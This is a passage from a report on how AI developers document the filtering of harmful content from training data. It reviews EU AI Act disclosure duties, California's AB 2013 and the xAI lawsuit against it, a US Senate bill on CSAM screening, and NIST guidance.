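| Cut-off | Discards a document if over 10% of its pages repeat | Keeps the best nine of 20 quality tiers of English web text | Not given |
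| Amount removed | Not given | 63% of tokens by rules, then half the rest by classifiers | Not given |
| Accuracy | Precision 89.5%, recall 92.0% | AUC of 0.949 on ordinary web pages | Not given |

A reader can't tell from this whether the filter for sexual content removed a thousand pages or a billion, or whether it removed sex education as well.

The company clearly knows how to keep such records. It lists corrupt or encrypted PDFs in a separate table, with the reason for each rejection. It also records the number of attempts, the final status and any error code for every document. As far as outsiders can tell, it keeps less thorough records of the pages it excludes as pornography.

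Reflection AI may keep equally good records of its safety filtering but have chosen not to publish them. The survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier found that technical reports in general have become vaguer about harmful text, so Reflection AI is not unusually secretive. Publishing four numbers for each safety filter would reveal very little to a competitor or a criminal.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main EU and US rules on training data requires an item-by-item exclusion log.

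| Source | Duty | Advice or voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Describe in general terms any measures to remove illegal content | Publish more detail, answer questions about particular websites |
| EU technical documentation | Record how the developer cleaned and filtered the data; some open models are exempt | None |
| EU code of practice | None for companies that don't sign | Use a standard form that covers CSAM and other unsuitable data |
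| California's disclosure law | Publish whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data | Describe the need for synthetic data |
| US Senate bill on CSAM screening | None as a bill | Follow future guidance on screening |
| NIST guidance | None | Assess training data for harmful content |

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including an open model, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training but not documents that a model only retrieves while in use. Developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

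In the part on illegal content, developers give a "general description of measures taken", such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers. The template describes these measures as "advisable" where the data is likely to include illegal material, so it doesn't oblige anyone to filter, though other laws do, especially those on CSAM. Developers don't have to disclose trade secrets, thresholds or error rates. The paragraph in the Beam report would probably come close to satisfying this part, although it doesn't mention terrorist content, which the template gives as an example.

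The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the developer has filled in the template properly, but not whether a particular work was in the data. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that trains a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

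The European Commission also recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. This disclosure is voluntary and concerns what went into the training data, but a developer who set up a service to handle these requests could also use it to answer questions about removals.

The technical documentation that the AI Act separately requires is closer to what an auditor needs. It covers how the developer cleaned and filtered the data and detected unsuitable sources. The AI Office can demand this documentation, but the public can't. The voluntary code of practice from July 2025 has a form for it, which mentions CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. For the most capable models, the code also lists filtering training data as a possible safety measure.

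California's law AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems released since 2022. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve items that the documentation must cover. One is whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. A developer might satisfy this item by writing only "Yes, to remove harmful content".

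The law covers more than the EU summary in one respect. According to the National Law Review, "training" in the law includes testing and validating a system. A developer may therefore have to mention its protected test sets in the public summary, but only in general terms, which shouldn't reveal the test questions.

xAI is trying to overturn the law. It argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March to suspend the law for xAI, and that an appeal court heard the case on 18 November. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty remained in force.

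In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, describes its brief in support of the California law. xAI fears that even a partial list of sources could help its rivals. That is plausible, but it is a weak reason to withhold a filter's error rate, and the law doesn't clearly require disclosing that rate. The law sets no penalties of its own, and Popular AI expects California to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

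In 2025, US Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill on screening training data for CSAM. As introduced, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance and would give developers who follow that guidance some protection from liability. The protection matters because developers who search for illegal images may end up possessing them.

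NIST's existing guidance is voluntary too. Its 2024 profile for generative AI suggests that developers assess their training data for obscenity, extremism, violence and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it does not require them to tell anyone what they find.
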